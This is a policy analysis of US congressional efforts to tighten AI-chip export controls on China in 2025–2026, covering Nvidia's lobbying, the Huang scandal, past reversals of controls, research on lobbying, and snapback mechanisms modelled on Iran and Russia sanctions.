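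| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking tools in China; gives allies 150 days to adopt similar controls | ASML, Tokyo Electron and American toolmakers |

The Chip Security Act is mainly a measure against smuggling, but it could also reduce Nvidia's legal sales. Chinese regulators objected to the possibility of tracking in the H20, and they would have a better reason to discourage purchases if American law required tracking. The requirement would be useful for a snapback, because officials would know more about where the chips were when they reimposed controls.

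The MATCH Act covers the machines that print and etch chips. It began as a ban on selling deep ultraviolet lithography systems, which print circuit patterns on silicon, to any Chinese buyer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Senate sponsors' version would also cut off every facility of five Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC, from foreign tools, servicing and technical support, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. The bill text from the U.S. Congress calls for allied governments to require licenses for sales to those facilities and to adopt a policy of denying those licenses.

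If the allies do not act within 150 days, Washington would apply its own controls to their companies through the same rule on foreign-made goods that it used against Huawei in 2020. Previously, Washington tightened its own controls first and then gave the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the deadline as a sign that Congress considers this grace period over.

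Much more existing revenue is at stake in the MATCH Act than in the other two bills. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together had about $19 billion in revenue from China in fiscal 2025, though the act would affect only part of it. American toolmakers already face US limits that their Dutch and Japanese competitors partly escape, so they would gain from equal treatment. But they would lose sales if the act led to tighter limits for everyone.

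### Votes in committee and a stalled bill

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, and a coordinated media campaign attacked it in the week before the committee vote. The campaign may have backfired, since one source quoted in *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* said it had improved the bill's chances. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2, and later approved the MATCH Act 36 to 8. Unlike the Senate's vote on the 2025 defense bill, these votes were about chips and chipmaking tools alone, so they are better evidence of what members of both parties wanted.

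The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 to send its defense bill to the floor, Small Wars Journal reports. On July 14, Banks announced that the bill would include the AI OVERWATCH Act (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). All three bills were in the manager's amendment, a package of changes that the senators in charge of a bill put together before debate. Their inclusion signaled broad support among senior senators, according to a news item (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026)).

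The same item reports that the amendment shortened the bar on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in late December 2026 and the bar took effect immediately, a two-year bar would last until a few weeks before he left office in January 2029. An 18-month bar would end in June 2028, leaving him almost seven months to approve Blackwell sales.

The bill then stalled for reasons unrelated to chips. On July 14, Senate Democrats voted against starting debate because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost. By mid-October, the full House had passed its defense bill, but the Senate still had only a committee's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The GAIN AI Act was further along at that point in 2025, because the full Senate had passed it, but it failed in the closed negotiations that followed. Such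 negotiations would also decide the fate of the 2026 bills.

Beijing objected as soon as the three measures entered the Senate bill, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). After the rare-earth restrictions of 2025, lawmakers had reason to take possible retaliation seriously.

### Nvidia and AMD try to remove the measures

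By late September the chipmakers were largely repeating their 2025 plan. Nvidia and AMD pressed the White House and senior Commerce officials to get lawmakers to strip or soften the measures, according to a September 29 Politico report relayed by Mills (2026) in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Huang was due at the White House that day for a meeting on AI with Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson. A week earlier, he and AMD's Lisa Su had attended a state dinner for Xi Jinping.

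Going through the White House made sense because few lawmakers would oppose the bills on their own, as the committee votes had shown, but Republican leaders might drop them if the president asked. Warren tried to make that harder with a September 22 letter pressing Trump to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations during Xi's visit.

The companies repeated their argument that restrictions would help Chinese chipmakers. Mills also cites a Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market would fall from about 40 percent in 2025 to about 8 percent by the end of 2026, while Huawei's would rise to about half. That forecast weakens the companies' case as much as it helps it, because Nvidia was losing the market even while Washington was licensing H200s. The loss was largely due to Beijing steering buyers to Chinese suppliers, so defeating the bills would not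 have won the market back.

Some conservatives publicly made the industry's case. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that lawmakers should keep the chip controls out of the defense bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. The politics had changed by the time his column appeared on November 17.

### Megaspeed and Huang's brief departure

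The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's products in roughly two years and that the Commerce Department was investigating it. Megaspeed denies diverting Nvidia chips to China.

In early November 2026, news organizations reported that Huang had had a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China, an accusation that Beijing denies. A Justice Department official has reported no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

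Huang resigned on November 12. Trump then called for his return, and the board reinstated him on November 23, saying this posed no national security risk. Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do" (Mascaro and Jalonick, 2026, *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings*).

The more important disclosure for export controls came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in November that the Commerce Department's delay in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed had frustrated him. Cabinet members rarely criticize each other's departments in public. His complaint supports the report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled other curbs on Nvidia, and the concern that Commerce could delay a snapback of export controls.

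The reason for Commerce's delay is less clear. BIS had lost many of its licensing staff, and investigators may want to gather evidence before a restriction alerts the company. Lutnick's frequent contact with Nvidia is another possible reason, but Bessent's complaint doesn't establish that Nvidia asked for the delay.

Within days of the first reports, lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that Congress had become more likely to pass the three measures (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Banks and Warren pointed out that members of Congress had asked the Commerce Department earlier in the year to suspend or reconsider Nvidia's licenses for China. The department had instead approved hundreds of thousands of chips.

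The reinstatement angered members of both parties, but the Republicans who objected most strongly had little left to fear from Trump. Senator John Cornyn, who had lost his primary to an opponent Trump endorsed, asked what evidence supported the claim that there was no security risk. Representatives Don Bacon, who was retiring, and Bill Huizenga, who had lost his seat, also criticized the decision. Mascaro and Jalonick found that senior Republican lawmakers were mostly quiet. Nvidia's standing in Congress had fallen, but Trump's support still protected Huang from criticism by much of the Republican Party.

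### The hearing of December 3

House committees questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1, and he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. Its chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, opened by saying that "Profit will never come before patriotism," according to the transcript published by Hendrix. Scott listed three ways around the controls that worried members of both parties: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access to chips abroad. He also demanded that Nvidia preserve all documents related to the inquiry.

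Scott's list concerned evasion of the rules, while Warren also attacked sales that the administration had approved. She said the main questions were how Huang had spent years increasing Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and why the government had let him. Republicans can join Scott's complaint more easily because it does not require them to criticize a decision by Trump.

Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In his prepared statement, he said that Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them there (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Both statements can be true, since Nvidia sells many of its chips through server makers and other intermediaries. But a company that profits from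 every sale has little reason to look closely at where its chips end up, which is the problem the Chip Security Act addresses.

Nvidia had moved toward the bill's requirements that week. On November 30, it announced that specialized cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. In 2025 the company had strongly opposed building tracking or remote shutoff features into its chips. Adopting its own system may help Nvidia persuade the Commerce Department to accept that system when the department writes the rules.

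Banks brought up the GAIN AI Act. He said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill and press him to abandon it, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment, according to Faisal. Nvidia spent roughly $5 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2025, so Banks overstated how much went toward defeating this bill.

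His question suggests that Huang had indicated some support for the legislation. If so, Nvidia changed its position quickly, since it had been trying to remove the measures two months earlier. The change would be sensible, because the bar covers chips that Trump has already refused to sell to China. Warren will also take over the Banking Committee in January, when Democrats gain control of Congress, and Nvidia could reasonably prefer a compromise now to a bill written under her.

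Huang also said that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for subpoenas of board members. The committee authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

### Scott's approval and the president's position

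Scott agreed on the day of the hearing to let negotiators attach the three bills to the defense bill. He chairs the Banking Committee, which handles export controls in the Senate, and leaders generally seek a chairman's approval before adding measures in his committee's jurisdiction. He had not publicly supported the bills before, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who needed to approve the measures, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them.

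As of December 4, Congress had not published the final text of the defense bill, though it could do so within days. Leaders could still change or remove the chip measures before publication. After that, both chambers would have to pass the bill and Trump would have to sign it.

Trump does not appear to have said publicly whether he supports the three bills. Although Sacks expressed opposition in January, the administration had not stated a position by mid-July. Banks has tried to win Trump's acceptance of the AI OVERWATCH Act by saying it reinforces the president's own policy. The Blackwell bar does reinforce that policy, but the 30-day review would limit Trump's freedom to approve other chips, including H200s.

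Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects Trump to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants more military spending and money for the Iran war (Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026)). But Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020 over other issues, though Congress overrode him nine days later. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. He expected a bargain in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and Congress gained more control over chips. His estimate is only a rough guide because he supports such measures and gave it before people had fully absorbed the news of Scott's approval.

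### Why the second attempt has gone further

Nvidia's current sales in China cannot explain why it defeated the 2025 measure but has so far not defeated the 2026 measures, because it had more sales there to protect in 2026.

| | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Three bills, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's licensed AI chip sales to China in the latest quarter | About $50 million | $2.4 billion, then halted |
| Effect on future sales | Could have blocked H200s while American demand exceeded supply | Bars Blackwells, which Trump already withholds, and adds a review for other chips |
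| White House | Opposed | No clear public position |
| Outcome | Negotiators removed it | Leaders agreed to include them by December 3 |

Future sales fit the pattern better. In late 2025 Nvidia was about to gain access to the Chinese market for a much stronger chip, and the GAIN AI Act could have blocked most of those sales. The 2026 Blackwell bar blocks sales that neither Nvidia nor its investors expect soon. The bill would probably affect the large Chinese orders for RTX Pro 5500s only if lawmakers set its limits below the current ones.

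Lawmakers also seem to have softened the parts that would have ended existing business. Mast's original bill would have canceled current licenses, but under the December agreement, as Faisal describes it, Washington could still allow H200 sales case by case. Negotiators also replaced the MATCH Act's ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a requirement to get American permission. ASML earns money from servicing machines it has already sold, so a ban would have immediately reduced its revenue. But the Dutch government's objections could explain the change just as well as ASML's lobbying, because Washington needs Dutch cooperation on many other controls.

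The revelations about Huang probably helped the bills, though they did not start the effort. The House committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act ten months earlier, and the three measures had been in the Senate package since July. But the GAIN AI Act had also had strong support at a similar stage, and White House opposition was enough to defeat it. In 2026, a president who had just saved Huang's job would have faced much more criticism for also protecting his company's sales. Scott first voiced public support during the scandal, a month after his party lost both chambers in an election, so it is hard to tell which mattered more to him.

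The H200 would be a harder test of Congress's willingness to limit Nvidia's revenue. If Beijing eased its import limits in 2027 and Nvidia applied for more licenses under the new law, lawmakers would have 30 days to block sales that had the president's support and willing Chinese buyers.

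## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Since 2018 Washington has tightened controls on Chinese buyers more often than it has relaxed them, but it reversed two of the tighter controls within 100 days. The table compares the main decisions and the quarterly sales at stake. The ZTE and Huawei figures for 2018 and 2019 cover all of their American suppliers, while the later figures cover only the companies named.

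| Decision | Sales at stake per quarter | Direction | Who decided | What the US received | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE ban, April 2018 | $0.6 billion | Tightened, then lifted | BIS imposed it, Trump lifted it | $1 billion fine and new management at ZTE | 89 days |
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | $2.8 billion | Tightened, with many licenses | Commerce Department under Trump | Nothing | More than seven years so far |
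| Chip rule, October 2023 | $2.9–3.6 billion (Nvidia, including other affected countries) | Tightened | Biden administration | Nothing | About 26 months for chips like the H800 |
| Huawei licenses revoked, May 2024 | At most $0.5 billion (Intel) | Tightened | Commerce Department under Biden | Nothing | At least eight months |
| H20 ban, April 2025 | $8.7 billion (Nvidia and AMD) | Tightened | Trump administration | Nothing | 96 days |
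| H20 sales allowed, July 2025 | Up to the same amount | Relaxed | Trump | Magnets, by Lutnick's account, and a promised 15 percent share | Still allowed, with few sales |
| H200 sales allowed, December 2025 | Almost no current sales, large hopes | Relaxed | Trump | 25 percent share | Still allowed, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Limits on renting chips abroad, November 2026 | No public estimate | Tightened | White House and Treasury | Nothing | Since November 16 |

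The money at stake is a poor guide to how long a control lasted. The H20 ban threatened about 15 times as much revenue per quarter as the ZTE ban but lasted only a week longer. Huawei's suppliers had nearly five times as much to lose as ZTE's, yet Huawei is still on the Entity List.

Trump decided to lift both of the short bans, and he was negotiating with Beijing each time. The Biden administration did not reverse either of its decisions in the table.

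### Present and hoped-for revenue

China provided 17 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year when Biden tightened the chip rule, and 9 percent in the half-year before Trump allowed H20 sales to China again. If Nvidia's current sales in China were what held Washington back, the pattern should have been the reverse. Dollar amounts don't fit that explanation either, because the April 2025 ban put more money at risk than any other decision in the table. The government reversed that ban three months later, when the decision concerned the same chip and many of the same customers, so revenue alone cannot explain both decisions.

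However, this test counts less against revenue as an obstacle than it seems to. Governments tighten controls while companies are still selling and loosen them after earlier controls have cut sales, so current revenue will tend to be high when controls tighten and low when they loosen, even if officials care a great deal about it. A fairer test would compare the controls Washington imposed with those it considered and dropped, but the public rarely learns about the dropped ones.

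The sales Nvidia hoped to make in China explain US decisions about its chips better than its current revenue there does. Hoped-for sales correctly predict four of six decisions: the reversal of the H20 ban, the H200 approval, the removal of the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill, and the Blackwell bar that congressional leaders accepted in December 2026. Nvidia hoped for large H20 and H200 sales and got its way in the first three, but it expected no Blackwell sales soon and has so far failed to stop the bar. Hoped-for sales don't explain the 2023 rule or the April 2025 H20 ban, because Washington tightened controls when Chinese companies had placed orders worth $5 billion and $16 billion, respectively. Current revenue correctly predicts only the Blackwell bar.

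Fitting four of the six cases is still weak support for the explanation based on expected sales. The H200 approval and the removal of the GAIN AI Act came within two days of each other, and the same White House was behind both, so they are not fully independent cases. Expected sales are large for almost any chip that companies lobby over, so this explanation predicts an industry victory nearly every time. It helps explain why Nvidia keeps lobbying, but it is less useful for explaining when that lobbying succeeds.

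### Other explanations for the reversals

**Bargaining with Beijing** fits the ZTE case best. American suppliers had little at stake, Xi appealed to Trump personally, and Trump mentioned the trade talks when he defended his decision. The November 2026 limits on renting chips fit worst, because BIS published them just as Trump was about to meet Xi. Treating them as leverage, which is how Bessent later described the H20 ban, would make the explanation hard to disprove, because it would then cover both concessions and restrictions before a summit. The H200 approval also fits poorly, since the one clear payment came from Nvidia and Beijing then kept most of the chips out.

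A **change of doctrine** would mean that officials came to believe selling older chips was safer than withholding them. The H200 approval fits this explanation well. Officials argued that sales would hold back Huawei, and they allowed a chip one generation behind while keeping Blackwell off the Chinese market. Bessent held this position during the Huang scandal, when it was unpopular. On November 20, 2026, he said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that older Nvidia chips needed no further limits, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The events of 2025 fit poorly, because the same administration banned the H20 and then, within 96 days, promised to license it again. Its officials' descriptions of the chip changed almost as quickly.

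The timing of the H20 reversal is the best evidence that **personal access to the president** influences export controls. Both the decision and the first licenses came within days of a meeting with Huang. But the H20 ban also came within days of the Mar-a-Lago dinner, and Huang's meetings with Biden's officials in 2023 did not stop that year's rule. Access seems to matter most when a president is willing to decide such questions himself and has not yet made up his mind.

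The scandal is further evidence of how close Trump and Huang are. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) recounts that Trump assured Nvidia's board that Huang posed no risk to national security, and that the board then reinstated him. During the 11 days Huang was out of the job, BIS published its limits on renting chips, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the first policy response to the scandal. Trump had reportedly approved action three times before Huang resigned, so the resignation may only have removed an obstacle to a decision Trump had already made.

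The explanation based on the **weakness of BIS against its own leadership** fits the H200 licensing best. Kessler reportedly pressed his staff to approve sales faster, sometimes over the objections of other departments. It fits the ZTE case worst, because an acting enforcement chief imposed a ban that could have destroyed a huge company, and the ban ended because the president overruled BIS. The explanation mostly concerns how well the government carries out a decision, so it can be true alongside any of the others.

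The cases suggest that a president's discretion matters more than the size of chipmakers' sales. Trump himself made every decision to relax controls, each during trade talks with China or soon after a truce. The industry gave him arguments for relaxing them and, in the H20 case, may have influenced which concession he chose.

### What research on business lobbying has found

Tariffs provide the closest thing to a large-scale test. When the first Trump administration put tariffs on most Chinese imports in 2018, companies could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products. These exemptions, like export licenses, were exceptions to a China policy that officials granted case by case, but the decisions were public, while license decisions are not.

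Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, examined all 52,746 requests, of which officials granted 12.9 percent. They used lobbying reports to identify which companies had lobbied on these tariffs, then compared success rates, controlling for industry, company size, political donations and whether the product was available elsewhere. Lobbying raised the chance of success by 10 to 16 percentage points, roughly doubling it, but most requests from companies that lobbied still failed.

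The effect of lobbying varied greatly with company size. It added about 4 points for small companies, too little to distinguish from chance, and about 45 points for very large ones. But it made almost no difference for very large manufacturers that owned subsidiaries in China. Eldes and colleagues suggest that officials wanted to protect American jobs and growth, and were reluctant to help companies whose gains would partly go to China. With service companies included, lobbying added 11 points for very large companies with Chinese subsidiaries and 30 points for those without.

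Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, studied about 7,000 requests from the same program. They used donations and lobbying from around the 2016 election, before the tariffs existed, so the spending was less likely to be a response to the tariffs. The table gives the effect of raising each kind of spending, relative to company size, by one standard deviation, a typical difference between companies. Officials granted 14.6 percent of the requests in this sample.

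| Political spending | Change in the chance of approval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.9 |
| Donations to Democrats | −3.4 |
| Lobbying | +2.2 |

Fotak and colleagues conclude that the administration was rewarding supporters and punishing opponents. Donating to Democrats hurt companies, which should not have happened if companies had won simply by giving officials useful information. Eldes and colleagues found no sign of such favoritism, but they asked a different question: whether donations to Republicans made a company's lobbying more effective.

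The first Trump administration also granted exemptions from its steel and aluminum tariffs. The Commerce Department ran that program under an inspector general's oversight, and Fotak and colleagues found that donations had no effect on its decisions. This is some reassurance about BIS, which is part of Commerce, because it shows that working in the department does not in itself make officials favor donors. But the steel program differed from the China program in other ways too, so the inspector general's oversight may not explain the result.

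These effects are large enough to matter for a snapback. Suppose the chance of a snapback would be 60 percent without lobbying. If lobbying lowered it by 10 to 16 points, the chance would still be at least 44 percent, above the one third needed to deter China in the earlier example. If lobbying lowered it by 45 points, the chance would be 15 percent, and China would break the deal. Nvidia is a very large company, but a chip license directly helps Chinese buyers, so the smaller effects may be the better guide.

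Research on sanctions supports the revenue explanation more strongly than the chip cases do. *The Imposition and Effectiveness of Sanctions* (Weber 2019) compared about 160 countries between 1989 and 2015. After controlling for repression, coups and other common reasons for sanctions, it found that doubling US exports to a country lowered the chance that the country was under US sanctions in a given year by about 3 percentage points. US sanctions were also milder against countries with which the United States traded more.

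China and Russia faced lighter sanctions than even their trade would predict. For 2009, Weber's model predicted that China would face sanctions of about 19 on a scale that runs to 36, enough for financial or even trade sanctions, but it faced only an arms embargo. Weber attributes much of the gap to lobbying, including a campaign by American companies to protect trade with China after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. The evidence for this comes from case studies, because the statistics cannot separate the effect of lobbying from a government's own wish to avoid harming its economy.

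Weber also argues that companies care more about what sanctions contain than whether they exist. Voters want their government to respond to bad behavior, and companies want the response to cost them little, so politicians can satisfy both with a mild measure. A survey of European companies about the sanctions on Russia fits this account. About 25 percent of affected companies had lobbied, compared with 10 percent of the others. Huawei's suppliers similarly asked for licenses to sell it ordinary parts, not for its removal from the Entity List. After a Chinese breach, the industry may therefore accept a snapback in principle and lobby for exceptions.

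Weber and Gerald Schneider found that American threats of sanctions succeeded more often than European ones, and they attribute this to the president's ability to act without the consent of other governments. In the chip cases, that ability has also made it easy for a president to undo controls.

There is less evidence on enforcement. *Enforcing economic sanctions by tarnishing corporate reputations* notes that agencies risk a backlash if they punish domestic companies as harshly as foreign ones. It argues that the Treasury's sanctions office makes prominent examples of some violators because companies worry more about their reputations than about fines. Nvidia turned to tracking software within weeks of the scandal, which is consistent with that argument.

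Foreign governments also lobby in Washington. Peksen and Peterson argue in *US Sanctions and Foreign Lobbying of the US Government* that countries lobby less when the United States sanctions them over security and more when the dispute is economic, because they see a better chance of negotiating a settlement in economic disputes. The Trump administration made chip controls look more like an economic dispute by trading the H20 for magnets and charging a share of H200 sales. China may therefore lobby harder against reimposing the controls.

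### Limits of the evidence

There are nearly as many explanations as independent cases. Trump made every decision to relax controls, and largely the same Biden officials made the 2023 and 2024 decisions. It is therefore impossible to say whether another president would have kept the H20 ban, or whether Biden's team would have held firm if China had cut off rare-earth magnets.

Much of the evidence about motives comes from anonymous officials, a memoir by a former adviser who had fallen out with Trump, and people who wanted credit for a decision. Companies' estimates of their losses are also partly arguments for lifting the controls.

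The studies of tariffs and sanctions have larger samples, but they cover other policies. A mistaken tariff exemption costs the government some revenue, while a mistaken chip license could help a rival's military, so officials may resist lobbying over chips more. On the other hand, the public can usually see who received a tariff exemption but not who received an export license.

Only the ZTE ban was a response to a broken agreement, and that agreement was with a company, not the Chinese government. Beijing's rare-earth controls of October 2025 came closest to a breach by the government, but they were a poor test of Nvidia's influence because Chinese companies had almost stopped buying the H20 by then.

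### Would a breach change the result?

A serious breach would make restoring controls look more valuable, because it would suggest that China was more dangerous than Washington had assumed. The more weight the government gave to industry profits, the more a breach would have to raise the expected security benefit. In the earlier example, that benefit was 10, profits at risk were 9 and other costs were 3. If the government gave profits no extra weight, the benefit would have to exceed 12, so a breach would have to raise it by more than a fifth. If the government counted profits double, the benefit would have to exceed 21, so a breach would have to more than double it.

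A president might also fear retaliation more than he did when he signed the AI agreement, because a China willing to break it might be willing to cut off magnet exports again.

The events of November 2026 show that alarm can quickly weaken an industry's political influence. Within days of the first reports about Huang, a spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation told Reuters that siding with Nvidia against Congress would now hurt the White House. Nash reports that the administration limited chip rentals abroad and that the Commerce Department restricted seven Asian companies. Tim Scott then publicly backed the three chip bills for the first time.

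However, the alarm did not have to overcome a large commercial interest, because Nvidia was not counting on AI chip sales to China. The administration also did not revoke the H200 licenses. The scandal revealed little about what China could do with the chips. It mainly made Nvidia less attractive to defend, which would lower the weight policymakers gave its profits more than it raised the security benefit of controls.

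A breach of an AI agreement could be more alarming than the scandal if it was easy to see and clearly dangerous. If China expelled inspectors from a data center or used a jointly developed model in a military attack, Nvidia would struggle to defend further sales. But after a late report or a dispute over how to count chips, the company could argue that the evidence was unclear and that a cutoff would only help Huawei, and a president who wanted to save the deal would have reason to agree.

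The alarm would also have to last. In 2018 the Senate's attempt to restore the ZTE ban collapsed within about a month. If reimposed controls ended as quickly as the ZTE and H20 bans did, they would do little harm to a country that had stocked up on chips before breaking the deal.

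## Rules that make reimposing controls harder to avoid

If China broke a deal and the president did nothing, American chip sales would continue. A law could reverse that default by restoring the controls unless someone acted to keep them off. Other rules could reduce the profits at risk, which would give chipmakers less reason to fight their return. It also matters who could undo these rules and how openly they would have to do it.

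### The Iran snapback

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from United Nations sanctions. If Iran cheated, Russia or China could have used their vetoes in the Security Council to block new sanctions. Resolution 2231, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), got around this by changing what the Council would vote on:

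1. A country in the deal notifies the Council that another member has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one in the first 10 days, the Council's president must.
3. Unless the Council adopts that resolution, the old sanctions return after the 30th day.

A Council resolution needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. Britain or France alone could therefore bring the sanctions back, and Russia and China could not stop them. Most Council members believed the United States lost this power when it left the deal in 2018, and they ignored its attempt to trigger the snapback two years later.

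Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on August 28, 2025, about seven weeks before the mechanism expired. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to nuclear inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The two sides did not reach an agreement. On September 19, four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The sanctions returned on September 27.

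France told the Council that Iran had been breaking the deal since 2019, so the three countries had waited six years to use a mechanism that nobody could block. They also had little trade with Iran left to protect, because American sanctions had driven out most large European companies, starting in 2018. The case shows that a rule that restores restrictions by default can defeat a foreign veto, but this rule did not have to overcome a powerful industry at home.

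Russia and China dispute that the sanctions legally returned. Russia said there were no grounds for using the mechanism, and China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal. According to a document circulated by the United Nations (2025), the complaining country first had to go through the deal's own dispute procedure. Britain replied that the resolution required only a notification.

The dispute has weakened enforcement. The snapback authorized a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions, but the Council never approved its members. In September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). The veto could make violations harder to detect, even though the two countries could not prevent the sanctions from returning.

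Congress could write a similar default for chips. Export licenses for China would lapse 30 days after an official reported that China had broken its agreement, unless Congress passed a law to continue them. Nvidia would then need majorities in both chambers to vote openly for continuing sales despite the reported breach.

A president could prevent this by making sure nobody filed the report. To make that harder, Congress could make the licenses lapse unless he certified every few months that China was complying. He could still certify falsely, but he would have to sign the claim himself.

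The president could also decline to enforce the rule. In 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended the order several times while he negotiated a sale. Apple and Google restored the app to their stores after the attorney general assured them they would not face penalties. Nvidia might ship chips on a similar assurance, though a later administration could prosecute it. Congress could also repeal the rule, since no Congress can bind a later one.

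### Sanctions that lapse in Europe

The European Union's sanctions on Russia have the opposite default, ending unless all 27 members agree to renew them. The EU normally renewed them every six months, so any member could regularly demand something in return for agreeing. In March 2026 the members kept more than 2,700 people and organizations on the list after intensive negotiations, according to the Latvian Foreign Ministry's *EU Member States agree to extend sanctions against Russia* (2026). Latvia said it had opposed politically motivated attempts to remove some of them.

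The EU's sanctions on Russia have lasted since 2014, so a policy that lapses unless renewed can still last. But the EU has tried to reduce the risk of a lapse. According to EEAS's *Russia’s war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026), it renewed its economic sanctions for 12 months in June 2026. The longer term halves the number of chances to block renewal.

The EU had gone further in December 2025 with the assets of Russia's central bank. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that members feared a single veto could force the EU to return the money, so they used an emergency clause in an EU treaty to freeze the assets indefinitely. SIEPS (2025), a Swedish research institute, notes that the clause requires only a qualified majority, meaning enough countries to represent most of the EU's population. Some lawyers argue in Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) that the EU exceeded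 its powers by using an economic clause for foreign policy.

A chip deal should put an expiry date on the relief from export controls, not on the controls themselves. The bar on Blackwell sales in the 2026 defense bill follows the European default of letting restrictions lapse unless they are renewed, since it could end after 18 months unless Congress extended it.

### Giving Congress time to object

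A 2017 law lets Congress review relief from American sanctions on Russia. Section 216, reprinted in the House's *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, requires the president to report to Congress before ending certain sanctions, waiving them for someone or issuing a license that significantly changes policy toward Russia. He must then wait 30 days, or 60 if he reports in late summer, unless Congress approves sooner.

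Congress can block the relief by passing a resolution of disapproval, but the president can veto it. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overrule the executive branch without sending the measure to the president. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so 34 senators are enough to sustain it. The AI OVERWATCH Act's 30-day review of chip licenses has the same weakness.

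Congress tested section 216 in January 2019, after the Treasury decided to lift sanctions on the Russian aluminum company Rusal and two related companies. The House voted 362 to 53 to keep the sanctions (Jalonick, 2019, *House votes overwhelmingly to maintain Russian sanctions*). In the Senate, 57 members supported the resolution, three short of the 60 needed to advance it and ten short of the 67 needed to override a veto. The Treasury had warned that keeping the sanctions could upset world aluminum markets. The companies and some European governments had lobbied for months to ease the sanctions, according to Reuters' *Senate Backs End to Sanctions on Firms Tied to Deripaska* (2019).

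Review laws can also leave gaps. Senator Gallego's office's *No Oil Profits for Enemies (NOPE) Act* (2026) points out that Section 216 does not cover most of the sanctions Washington imposed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. A president may also decide that a review law does not apply. The Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) explains that a 2015 law requires the president to submit any agreement "related to the nuclear program of Iran" but does not define the phrase. If he did not submit an agreement, Congress would lose both the review and a provision for stopping the release of funds after a breach. A president could easily describe an AI deal with China as part of a trade truce and decide that a review law did not cover it.

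The larger problem for a snapback is that Section 216 lets Congress object before relief begins, but not after the other side breaks its promise. Congress would get another chance if relief lasted only a few months and each renewal required a new review.

A statutory ban with temporary waivers works similarly. Congress bans the sales, and the president may suspend the ban for a limited time. A law on payments for Iranian oil, for example, lets the president waive certain sanctions for 120 days at a time if he sends Congress a report and certification. The sanctions return when a waiver expires unless he renews it. In May 2018 Trump reimposed sanctions on Iran largely by ending such waivers.

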